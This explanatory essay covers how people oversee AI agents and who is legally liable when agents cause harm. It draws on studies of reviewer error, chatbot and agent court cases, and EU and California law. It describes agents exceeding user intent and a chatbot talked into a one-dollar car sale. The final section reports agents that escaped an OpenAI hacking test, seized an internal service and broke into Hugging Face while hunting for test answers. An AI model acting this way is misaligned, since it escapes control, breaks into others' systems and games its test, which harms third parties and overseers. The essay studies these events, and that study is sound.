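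Real mistakes are harder to catch than planted ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A person who knows what they asked for can judge this better, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The check also blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent that took 2,000 harmless actions a day would have about eight blocked, few enough for a person to review properly.

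Direct supervision can work too, at least for short tasks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to trick people into things like accepting hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when they were supervising an agent. They often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's plan and its actions, and some missed actions because the screen changed too fast.

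Audits are more useful if overseers learn from them what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they caught rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Practice may explain some of the rise, since everyone got the feedback. A company could also plant harmless errors for its overseers to find, much as airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images. It would then know roughly what share of errors its overseers catch.

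It also helps if overseers can undo mistakes they missed. The freight company could let its agent book only carriers that allow free cancellation, and have a person check each booking before the goods leave the warehouse. This doesn't work for every action, since restoring a deleted file is much easier than unsending an email.

Public documents suggest that developers have paid less attention to safeguards than to agents' abilities. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical guides and similar sources on agents. Forty clearly explained how the agent used its tools, and 37 how the system recorded or monitored its actions. Only six clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, four described a checker independent of the agent, two described a way to repair the damage, and one described a way for people to challenge what had happened.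 One person did most of the classifying, and companies may have safeguards that they don't publish. Shi and DiFranzo call the underlying problem the "reduced-supervision paradox". An agent is more useful when people don't have to watch it as much, but accountability then depends more on whatever replaces their supervision.

### When the overseer should answer

It is fair to blame an overseer for approving a harmful action if a reasonably careful person in the same position would have stopped it. That person would need to see the action in time, understand it, have the power to stop it, and have few enough other actions to review. An engineer who gets one request a week to delete a live database, with a clear warning attached, and approves it unread has no good excuse. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed one kind of defect 61 per cent of the time. A reviewer who misses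 that kind of defect usually has a good excuse, because most people would have missed it too.

Workload is the easiest of these conditions to check. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action can review 960 in an eight-hour day without a break. A company that assigns someone 2,000 a day has chosen to leave more than half unread, even if its policy requires human approval.

Excusing overseers may make them careless, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things. But a company can require overseers to explain their approvals without making them answer for every loss. Overseers can also fairly answer for things that only they know, such as whether they still understand the requests and can keep up with them. An overseer who no longer can should say so, and shares the blame for what follows if they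 keep quiet and go on approving. If they report the problem and the company changes nothing, the company is to blame.

The company can answer for much more because it decides how many actions each overseer reviews and whether an automated check backs up the review. It can also measure how often its overseers miss something. In the freight case, the directors can reasonably ask the manager why nobody limited the agent before switching it on. But no request or warning about the new carrier reached the manager, so the company, rather than the manager, should answer to the clinic for the booking.

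## Can a company escape liability by saying that its agent acted alone?

The freight company should answer to the clinic for the booking, but a court would need a legal basis for holding it liable. The company's lawyers might argue that the AI agent chose the carrier alone. A few defendants have tried versions of this argument, and judges have quickly rejected them.

To hold the company liable, a court first has to treat the agent's action as the company's, a step lawyers call attribution. Attribution alone does not mean the company owes anything. When an employee's lorry skids on ice and hits a car, the driving counts as the company's, but the company may owe nothing if the driver was careful.

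### Tool, employee or publication

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't own money, make a contract in its own name or be a defendant. Courts have had to fit agents into three existing legal categories.

A court can treat the agent as a tool, like a crane, so that whatever it does counts as the act of the person operating it. Or a court can compare the agent to an employee, or to an agent in the older legal sense, a person authorized to act for someone else. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work (vicarious liability), and a legal agent can bind a client to a contract. Software can't be an employee or a legal agent, because both have to be persons, but the comparison suits software that can misunderstand or exceed its instructions. A court can also treat what the software writes as the company's own publication, like a brochure.

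| Model | Whose act is it? | What might the company still argue? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user's own | Somebody else was using it |
| Employee or legal agent | Another's, but the company answers for it | It went outside its job or authority |
| Publication | The company's own | Nobody was entitled to rely on it |

Whether an AI agent is compared to an employee or to a tool can affect the company's liability. An employer may escape liability for what an employee does outside the job, such as a delivery driver who robs a bank on a day off. A tool such as a crane can't act outside its job in this way, so a company that wants to disown its AI agent would do better with the employee comparison.

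### False answers from chatbots

The best-known case is a dispute over a small airline refund. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page of the website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

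In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on the site. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

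Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness as well as a false statement. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had offered no information about what kind of chatbot it was. A company with records of thorough testing would have had a stronger argument that it took reasonable care, but the records would not have helped it deny that the chatbot's words were its own.

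In May 2026, a German court considered a much fuller version of the autonomy argument. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, used a chatbot to answer patients' questions and book appointments. The company's managing directors are two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When someone asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot replied that they were, though neither had qualified as a specialist. In later answers it gave them specialist titles that don't exist. A consumer association sued under unfair competition law, which prohibits misleading claims about a business's qualifications.

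Aesthetify replied that the chatbot generated its answers statistically and that nobody controlled them individually, so the false ones did not result from any human decision. It said nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. An outside firm had built the chatbot, and Aesthetify maintained that this firm had trained it only on Aesthetify's own material, which did not contain the error.

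The Higher Regional Court of Hamm accepted that no human had decided on the chatbot's individual answers, but held Aesthetify liable because people had decided to put the chatbot on the website and how to set it up. The judges compared the chatbot to an online contract generator, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had attributed to its operator in 2021 although no human took part in drafting each contract. They also noted that after the complaint, Aesthetify had the chatbot changed, with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist", and the false answers stopped. Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot because it could fix it so easily.

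This last argument is weaker for agents that are harder to fix. One filter can stop a chatbot from awarding a medical title, but no filter will stop every kind of bad bargain a purchasing agent could make. The judges also reasoned that, even if foreseeability mattered, a careful business would have expected patients to ask about qualifications and would have checked the answers before launch. That reasoning would still apply to agents that are harder to fix. The judges did not decide whether a company is liable for falsehoods that a user provokes with leading questions.

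DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the Hamm and Air Canada rulings as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content. Neither case involved much money. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that in the Hamm case, Aesthetify had to stop making the claims and pay €260 in costs, and that the ruling was not yet final in June.

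Sixteen days after the Hamm decision, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. One summary had wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams under shifting names (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, 2026). Search engines in Germany have long had some protection from liability when they only point to what others have written. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court refused to extend that protection because the summaries are newly worded, they contain claims found in no source, and the people they harm would otherwise have no remedy.

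One of these grounds is that the publisher would have nobody to sue if a false claim appeared in no source and Google hadn't made it either. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the summaries for themselves. The order is only an interim injunction, and Google plans to appeal, reports Security Management, a trade magazine.

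### Software that rejects job applicants

An American case about hiring comes closer to the employee model. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection came at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he sued the software firm, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

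Workday objected that it only supplied software and was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the main claims continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent. If Mobley's account was right, the employers had let Workday do part of their traditional job by deciding which applicants to reject and which to consider further. Lin warned that treating software's decisions differently from human ones could gut anti-discrimination law. In May 2025 the court let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

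The legal agent in this case is Workday the company, not its software, so the ruling doesn't make programs into employees. It does suggest that a system provider can share liability for what its product decides on a customer's behalf. The clinic could not simply rely on the ruling in a claim against the firm that built the purchasing agent, because the relevant American statutes expressly extend an employer's duties to its agents, and the law of negligence has no such provision for freight.

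### Amazon v. Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled in a case about an AI agent that can shop on Amazon from inside a user's own account. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional part of Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, and Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept the Assistant out while the case went on.

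Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. The outcome of the appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the Assistant works:

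1. The user asks it to find a product.
2. The browser, which runs on the user's computer, loads a page from Amazon.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions on where to go next, and the browser follows them.

Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address at checkout. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the site, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's. Amazon also pointed out that Perplexity had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper.

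The judges sided with Perplexity. They first ruled that the Assistant could not be liable, because "whoever" in the statute refers to people and organisations. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity could have been liable as an organisation, but the judges held that accessing a computer means entering it, and that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, while Perplexity's machines had not.

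The same court had earlier gone the other way in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, holding a company liable after its systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the judges distinguished that case because the messages did not first pass through a user's machine. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an AI browser. American courts are supposed to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. A parallel claim under California's anti-hacking law also failed, although that law defines access more broadly.

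Perplexity won by arguing that a user was directing the Assistant, which is nearly the opposite of claiming that the agent acted alone. The judges treated the visits to Amazon as the user's acts rather than the company's.

The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. The IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* observes that those terms address users who deploy or allow an agent, not outside firms such as Perplexity. A shopper whose Assistant breaks those terms may therefore be the one in breach. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring its claims against Perplexity's users, and doubts the answer is easy.

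The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence. They decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger panel, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest attempt on 10 September and left the ruling in place. The case continues in the lower court.

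### Agents that nobody is directing

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning suits an agent that helps someone shop. The judges found that the Assistant could not work without a user's direction, and they relied on the fact that everything went through the user's computer. Cooley thinks an agent with more autonomy, or one that contacts a website's servers directly, could lead to a different result.

Suppose that the freight company's purchasing agent runs on its system provider's servers, and overnight it logs in to the booking site of a carrier that bans automated visitors. The provider's computers connect to the carrier's without going through a browser at the freight company, so the provider seems to be the party that accessed the site. But the provider did not pick the site and had no interest in whether this booking went through. The freight company wanted the booking only in the sense that it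 wanted lower costs. If the agent is still a tool, someone must be using it, but it is no longer obvious whether that is the provider or the freight company.

It is unclear whether more autonomy makes a company more or less liable for what its agent does. ZwillGen suggests that courts may look at how much control the developer has over the agent's dealings with a site. But an agent that depends less on its user may also depend less on its developer, and then a test based on control becomes hard to apply.

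### California's ban on the excuse

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This wording covers model developers, system providers and deployers, and probably private users.

Legislators were mostly acting preemptively. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' briefing for senators, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which the argument had succeeded. Its only example of an attempt is Air Canada, and its account is a little unfair to the airline. It repeats a news report that says Air Canada called its chatbot a "separate legal entity", but the phrase comes from Rivers, who was describing what the airline's argument amounted to.

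TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that judges would read the bill as a ban on all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Before passing it, the Senate added a clarification. A defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may still show that somebody else was at fault. If the clinic sued the freight company in California, the company's arguments would fare as follows:

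| What the company might argue | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agent chose the carrier by itself | No |
| The medicines had spoiled before the new carrier collected them | Yes (causation) |
| Nobody could have expected an agent to hire a carrier like this | Yes (foreseeability) |
| The firm that built the agent concealed a known fault | Yes (comparative fault, which can reduce the company's share) |

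A company can still make much of the forbidden argument by saying that it could not have foreseen what the agent did, since an agent's autonomy is often the reason nobody foresaw it. But the company then has to argue about what a reasonable business would have expected, which it could have hoped to avoid under the old argument. The clinic can reply that a bad carrier was predictable, even if this particular one was not.

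The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create a claim, so the clinic would still have to prove that the company was careless or find another basis for holding it liable.

### Is the freight company bound by the booking?

The freight company also has obligations to the two carriers. Its agent cancelled one contract and made another, and no human agreed to either step. If a contract requires a meeting of minds, it is fair to ask who reached the new agreement.

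Legislatures dealt with the simplest version of this objection long ago. Under section 15 of Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed what an automated system did, even if both parties used such systems. Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. The Act's official comments take the tool view, that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. They also mention the possibility that such agents might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and leave it to the courts to adapt.

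These rules prevent a company from escaping merely because no human was involved. It may still have a better reason, such as a mistake.

### Whose mistake counts?

Singapore's leading case on mistakes by software began in April 2017, when a fault cut Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange off from outside market prices. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program with a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate, for when it had too little market data. Quoine's software had to buy ether to close out some customers' positions, and it bought from B2C2 at that price. No human was aware of the trades as they happened. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

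Under Singapore law, a party can sometimes get out of a contract if it was mistaken about a term and the other side knew. Computer programs don't know anything, so in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) the Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority chose the programmer's, from the writing of the program until the trade, because these programs did only what their programmers had told them to do. Quoine lost because it could not show that B2C2's programmer had expected the program's fallback price to apply only to people who were making a mistake, and had meant to take advantage of them.

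Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting on the case, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades and their circumstances. In his view, such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test is hard to apply to AI agents, which do not follow fixed instructions. Nobody who trained the purchasing agent's model had an opinion about the price of refrigerated transport or was trying to exploit anyone with it. The nearest equivalent of B2C2's programmer is perhaps whoever set the agent's goal and limits, but that person may not have thought about prices either. Mance's approach works better because it considers only how an imaginary trader would view the facts of the deal. The trial judge had already said that the law would probably need to develop for computers that could be said to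 have minds of their own.

Neither approach helps the freight company. If the company believed that its agent would use only vetted carriers, it was mistaken about the agent, not about the terms of the booking, and the new carrier had no reason to suspect the mistake.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from UNCITRAL, the UN body for international trade law, deals more directly with actions the user didn't expect. It takes effect only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law treats an automated system's action as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

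In 2023 a man persuaded a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. He could not have enforced the deal under this rule, because he knew that the dealer did not expect its chatbot to agree to such a sale. The unvetted carrier is in a much stronger position. Its customers normally want cheap transport, and it had no way of knowing that this one would have preferred another carrier.

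### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the freight company had told the agent to spend no more than S$20,000 on any booking, and the agent spent S$50,000 on one. If a human buyer had done this, the company might still be bound under the doctrine of apparent authority. A company has to honour an unauthorised deal if the company itself gave the other side good reason to think that the buyer had authority. Giving someone the title of purchasing manager and a company email address is often enough. The spending limit does not protect the company if the carrier did not know about it.

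The impression of authority must come from the company, not only from the buyer. The finance manager of Asia Pacific Breweries, a Singapore company, used forged board resolutions to borrow more than S$100 million from banks in the company's name. The courts held that the company was not bound by the loans because it had never told the banks that he could take them out.

Strictly, apparent authority applies only to persons. A court could reach the same result for an AI agent by treating it as a tool and treating messages from the company's account as the company's own. In both cases, an agent's own claim to have authority should count for very little. A carrier that receives an unusually large order from an unfamiliar agent would be wise to confirm it with the company, or to check the agent's permissions if the company publishes them.

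The freight company is therefore probably stuck with the new booking. The cancellation will probably stand too. If the contract with the reliable carrier allowed cancellation, the agent exercised the company's right to cancel. If it didn't, the company has broken the contract and owes that carrier damages. (None of this compensates the clinic, which was not a party to either contract.)

### Crimes that require intent

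Contract law mostly judges people by what they appear to have agreed, so it can apply even when nobody actually intended the agreement. Criminal law often requires actual intention. Suppose the purchasing agent got its low price by telling the carrier that the medicines were ordinary goods. A human buyer who did this knowingly might be guilty of fraud, but nobody at the freight company told the lie, knew about it or wanted it.

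A court can attribute the message to the company, but fraud also requires a dishonest state of mind, and here there is none to attribute. Under the traditional English rule, a company has a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" had one. American federal courts can attribute the intent of any employee acting within the job and partly for the company's benefit. Both rules require a human being who had the intent. The anti-hacking statute in Amazon's case also requires intent, so if an agent breaks into another firm's systems unprompted, prosecutors would need to find a person who meant to gain access. AB 316 would not help them, because it applies to claims by an injured plaintiff.

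A newer British offence, in force since September 2025, was meant to make companies easier to convict. A large organisation can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud by its employees, legal agents and other associates, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors don't have to find a guilty director, but they must show that some person committed a fraud, and an AI agent is not a person. Calling the agent a tool makes it easy to hold companies liable in civil cases, but it makes this offence harder to prove.

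The gap is smaller than it seems. Someone who deliberately uses an AI agent to commit fraud is as guilty as someone who sends an unwitting child to steal. A manager who suspects that the agent is lying and deliberately avoids finding out may be treated as if they knew. That could apply to some people who, like the participants in the die-rolling experiment, choose a vague instruction so that a machine will cheat for them. Many offences, including some pollution and food safety offences, don't require intent.

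Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, argues that a company's intentions can be found in the systems it chooses to run. By that reasoning, a freight company would have intended to deceive carriers if it noticed its agent lying to them every week and left it switched on, but not if the agent lied once, unexpectedly.

That second company should probably be acquitted of fraud, because the prosecution would have failed to prove something that it has to prove against any defendant. The agent's autonomy would still not be an excuse. If the carrier sued over the false statement, the company could not defend itself in California by saying that the agent acted alone, and judges in Canada and Germany have already rejected similar arguments. The company would have to argue that it had been careful.

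## Can a person harmed by an agent get compensation under present law?

A company that can't blame its agent can still argue that it was careful. In most claims between strangers it doesn't even have to prove this, because the injured party has to prove that it was careless. The clinic had no contract with the freight company, so its most obvious claim is in negligence, and it must establish four things:

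- Duty: the freight company owed the clinic a duty to take reasonable care.
- Breach: the company did not take that care.
- Causation: the medicines would not have spoiled if it had.
- Damage: the clinic suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

### Duty and damage

A Singapore court would probably find that the freight company owed the clinic a duty of care, because a business that arranges transport for other people's medicines can foresee that a bad carrier will spoil them. Businesses aren't normally liable for the carelessness of independent contractors, so the company might blame the carrier. But a business must take reasonable care in choosing its contractors, and the freight company left that choice to its agent.

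Compensation is harder to get from the model developer. The developer could foresee that some agent would eventually cause someone a loss, but courts usually require a closer connection to the victim than that. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees gaps in liability for agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

Damage is the easiest element for the clinic, because courts readily compensate owners for ruined property. But agents often cause purely financial losses, for example by selling shares at the wrong price or getting a business locked out of its account. Courts in many countries are reluctant to make a careless stranger pay for such losses, since one mistake can cost thousands of businesses money. If the medicines had arrived intact but a week late, the clinic might have lost a lot of income from cancelled appointments and recovered none of it.

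### Breach

American courts sometimes use the Learned Hand test, named after a judge, to decide whether a company was careless. Herbosch (2025) explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that a defendant is liable under this test only if preventing the harm would have cost less than the expected harm. Courts in Singapore and England weigh similar factors without the formula.

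Suppose the freight company would have to spend S$20,000 a year to keep a list of approved carriers and restrict its agent to them. If the list cut the yearly chance of losing a S$1,000,000 shipment from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, it would save S$30,000 a year on average, and the company would be careless not to keep it. If the list cut the chance only to 3 per cent, it would save S$10,000 a year on average, and the company could reasonably do without it.

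But hardly anyone knows these percentages for a purchasing agent. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks negligence is hard to show while norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. He also thinks negligence liability can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

The clinic could still make a good case. The freight company let its agent make payments without approval, which IMDA's framework advises against, and gave it no list of vetted carriers. As more agents' mistakes become public, companies will also find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected them.

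### Causation

The clinic must prove both that the freight company was careless and that care would probably have saved the medicines. The evidence on human oversight makes the second surprisingly difficult to prove.

If the clinic argues that a person should have reviewed the booking before it was made, the company can reply that the person would have approved it anyway. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues tested fixed only 39 per cent of hidden defects. If the company's overseers would have done no better, a review would probably not have stopped the booking. The clinic would then get nothing, because the ordinary rule requires a probability above 50 per cent that the review would have stopped it. A company therefore runs less risk of liability for omitting human review when people are bad at overseeing agents.

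Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical malpractice. When a doctor's mistake may have prevented a patient's recovery, some courts award the full loss multiplied by the probability that the mistake caused it. The clinic would then get 39 per cent of S$1,000,000, or S$390,000. This seems fairer than awarding all or nothing, but American states differ on when to allow it, and in 2005 Britain's highest court refused to apply it to a patient whose doctor had diagnosed cancer late.

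The clinic would do better to complain that the company did not block all bookings with unvetted carriers. A block would have prevented the agent from making this booking, however inattentive the staff were.

### Proving fault from outside

The clinic also has an evidence problem. The freight company has the logs, the system provider knows how it built the agent, and there may be nobody who can explain why the agent chose this carrier.

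Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to look inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. An English court reasoned similarly in 1863, when it let a pedestrian sue over a barrel of flour that had fallen on him from a warehouse, though he could not show what anyone inside had done wrong. Barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

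Inferring carelessness from an event works best when the event hardly ever happens without it. Running a red light qualifies, but hiring a bad carrier may not, since careful human buyers sometimes do that too. The clinic would have a stronger argument if the agent had booked an unrefrigerated truck for medicines labelled "keep cold".

The clinic may also be able to rely on the law of bailment if the freight company ever took charge of the medicines, for instance in its own warehouse. Someone who looks after another person's goods generally has to show that they took proper care if the goods come to harm, even if they had no contract with the owner. The burden of proof would then fall on the freight company, which has the records.

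### Agents as products

The clinic's task would be much easier under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful. Claimants are seeking it anyway. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in California, claims both strict product liability and negligence, so that if one theory fails the other may survive.

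American product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, is less strict than its reputation suggests. Herbosch explains that a manufacturer is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a faulty sensor in one car. But most of an AI system's errors come from its training, and courts usually treat these as design defects. A claimant then has to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to proving negligence. Herbosch proposes treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect, so that developers would be strictly liable for it.

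Manufacturers also have a duty to warn users about risks. A system provider might have to tell the freight company that its agent could hire carriers nobody has vetted. The warning would help the freight company but wouldn't protect the clinic, which never saw the agent or its manual. A clear warning might even weaken the clinic's claim against the provider, since the freight company would have known the risk and taken it.

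It isn't certain that an AI system counts as a product. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* quotes Robin Feldman, a law professor, who asks whether AI models are more like libraries or more like "active advisors or participants". That question is difficult for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but the library comparison fits poorly when an agent takes actions such as booking a truck.

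### The EU's new directive

European Union Directive 2024/2853 defines software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An agent released in November 2026 therefore falls under the old rules, unless its manufacturer later changes it substantially.

Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the directive, adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.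 This is almost the opposite of what Matthias expected, which was that makers would not be responsible for machines whose behaviour they could not predict.

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but gets help. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective if:

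- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

Sometimes the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court must then presume a defect if the claimant shows that one was likely, and the same applies to causation. Under a recital, claimants in AI cases don't have to explain how the system works to show that they face this difficulty. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

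In most countries, the maker can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under its control. This is much harder to prove than reasonable care, but it might sometimes protect the maker of an agent that behaves in a completely new way. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for the agent.

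### Whom the directive protects

The clinic would probably get nothing under this directive even if the whole affair had happened in Germany. Only natural persons, meaning individual human beings, can claim compensation, and the clinic is presumably a company. Here is how several people affected by a defective purchasing agent would fare:

| Who suffers the loss | Can they claim? |
|---|---|
| The company that runs the clinic, for its ruined stock | No, because it is not a natural person |
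| A doctor who personally owns the clinic's stock | No, because the stock is only for professional use |
| A patient whose own medicines spoil on the way to their home | Yes |
| A patient who falls ill after taking a spoiled medicine | Yes |
| A user whose agent wastes their savings on useless bookings | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The last row may be the most important. Personal agents are most likely to harm people by losing their money, exposing their private information or treating them unfairly, and the directive covers none of these harms on their own. It does cover the destruction of data that isn't for professional use, such as family photographs.

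The freight company would also be the wrong defendant. The manufacturer, which for an agent is the system provider, and the developer of a defective component, such as the model, are liable first. If they are outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A deployer is liable only if it also fills one of these roles or substantially modifies the agent. If the agent worked as designed and the patient objected to how the freight company used it, the patient would have to sue for negligence instead.

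### The directive that failed

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with these negligence claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have created a presumption of causation. If a claimant showed that the defendant was at fault and that an AI system's output caused the damage, the court could often have presumed that the fault led to the output. Both businesses and individuals could have used the directive.

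This could have helped the clinic, which can show that the freight company failed to limit its agent and that the agent's booking led to the loss, but may struggle to show that the failure led to the booking. But member states and industry doubted that the law was necessary, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

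The product liability directive does not by itself give a person rights against a private company. Member states must first write it into national law, and they have until 9 December 2026 to do so. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025, but it needed parliament's approval to become law. If a country misses the deadline, its courts can follow the directive only as far as the wording of existing national law allows, though an injured person may be able to sue the government for the delay.

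### The Hugging Face intrusion

The largest test of present law so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's hacking tests. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and the timeline that Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compiled give these dates:

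| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its research environment. Staff trace it to a hacking test but advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
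| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. But according to OpenAI's report, OpenAI told Hugging Face. In both versions, OpenAI did not notice for about six days after the break-in ended.

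In its first announcement, in July, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and accepted that it pointed to a need for better protections and monitoring during tests. It later conceded in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Neither statement is an admission of negligence, and the announcement does not mention compensation.

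### Subpoenas and lawsuits

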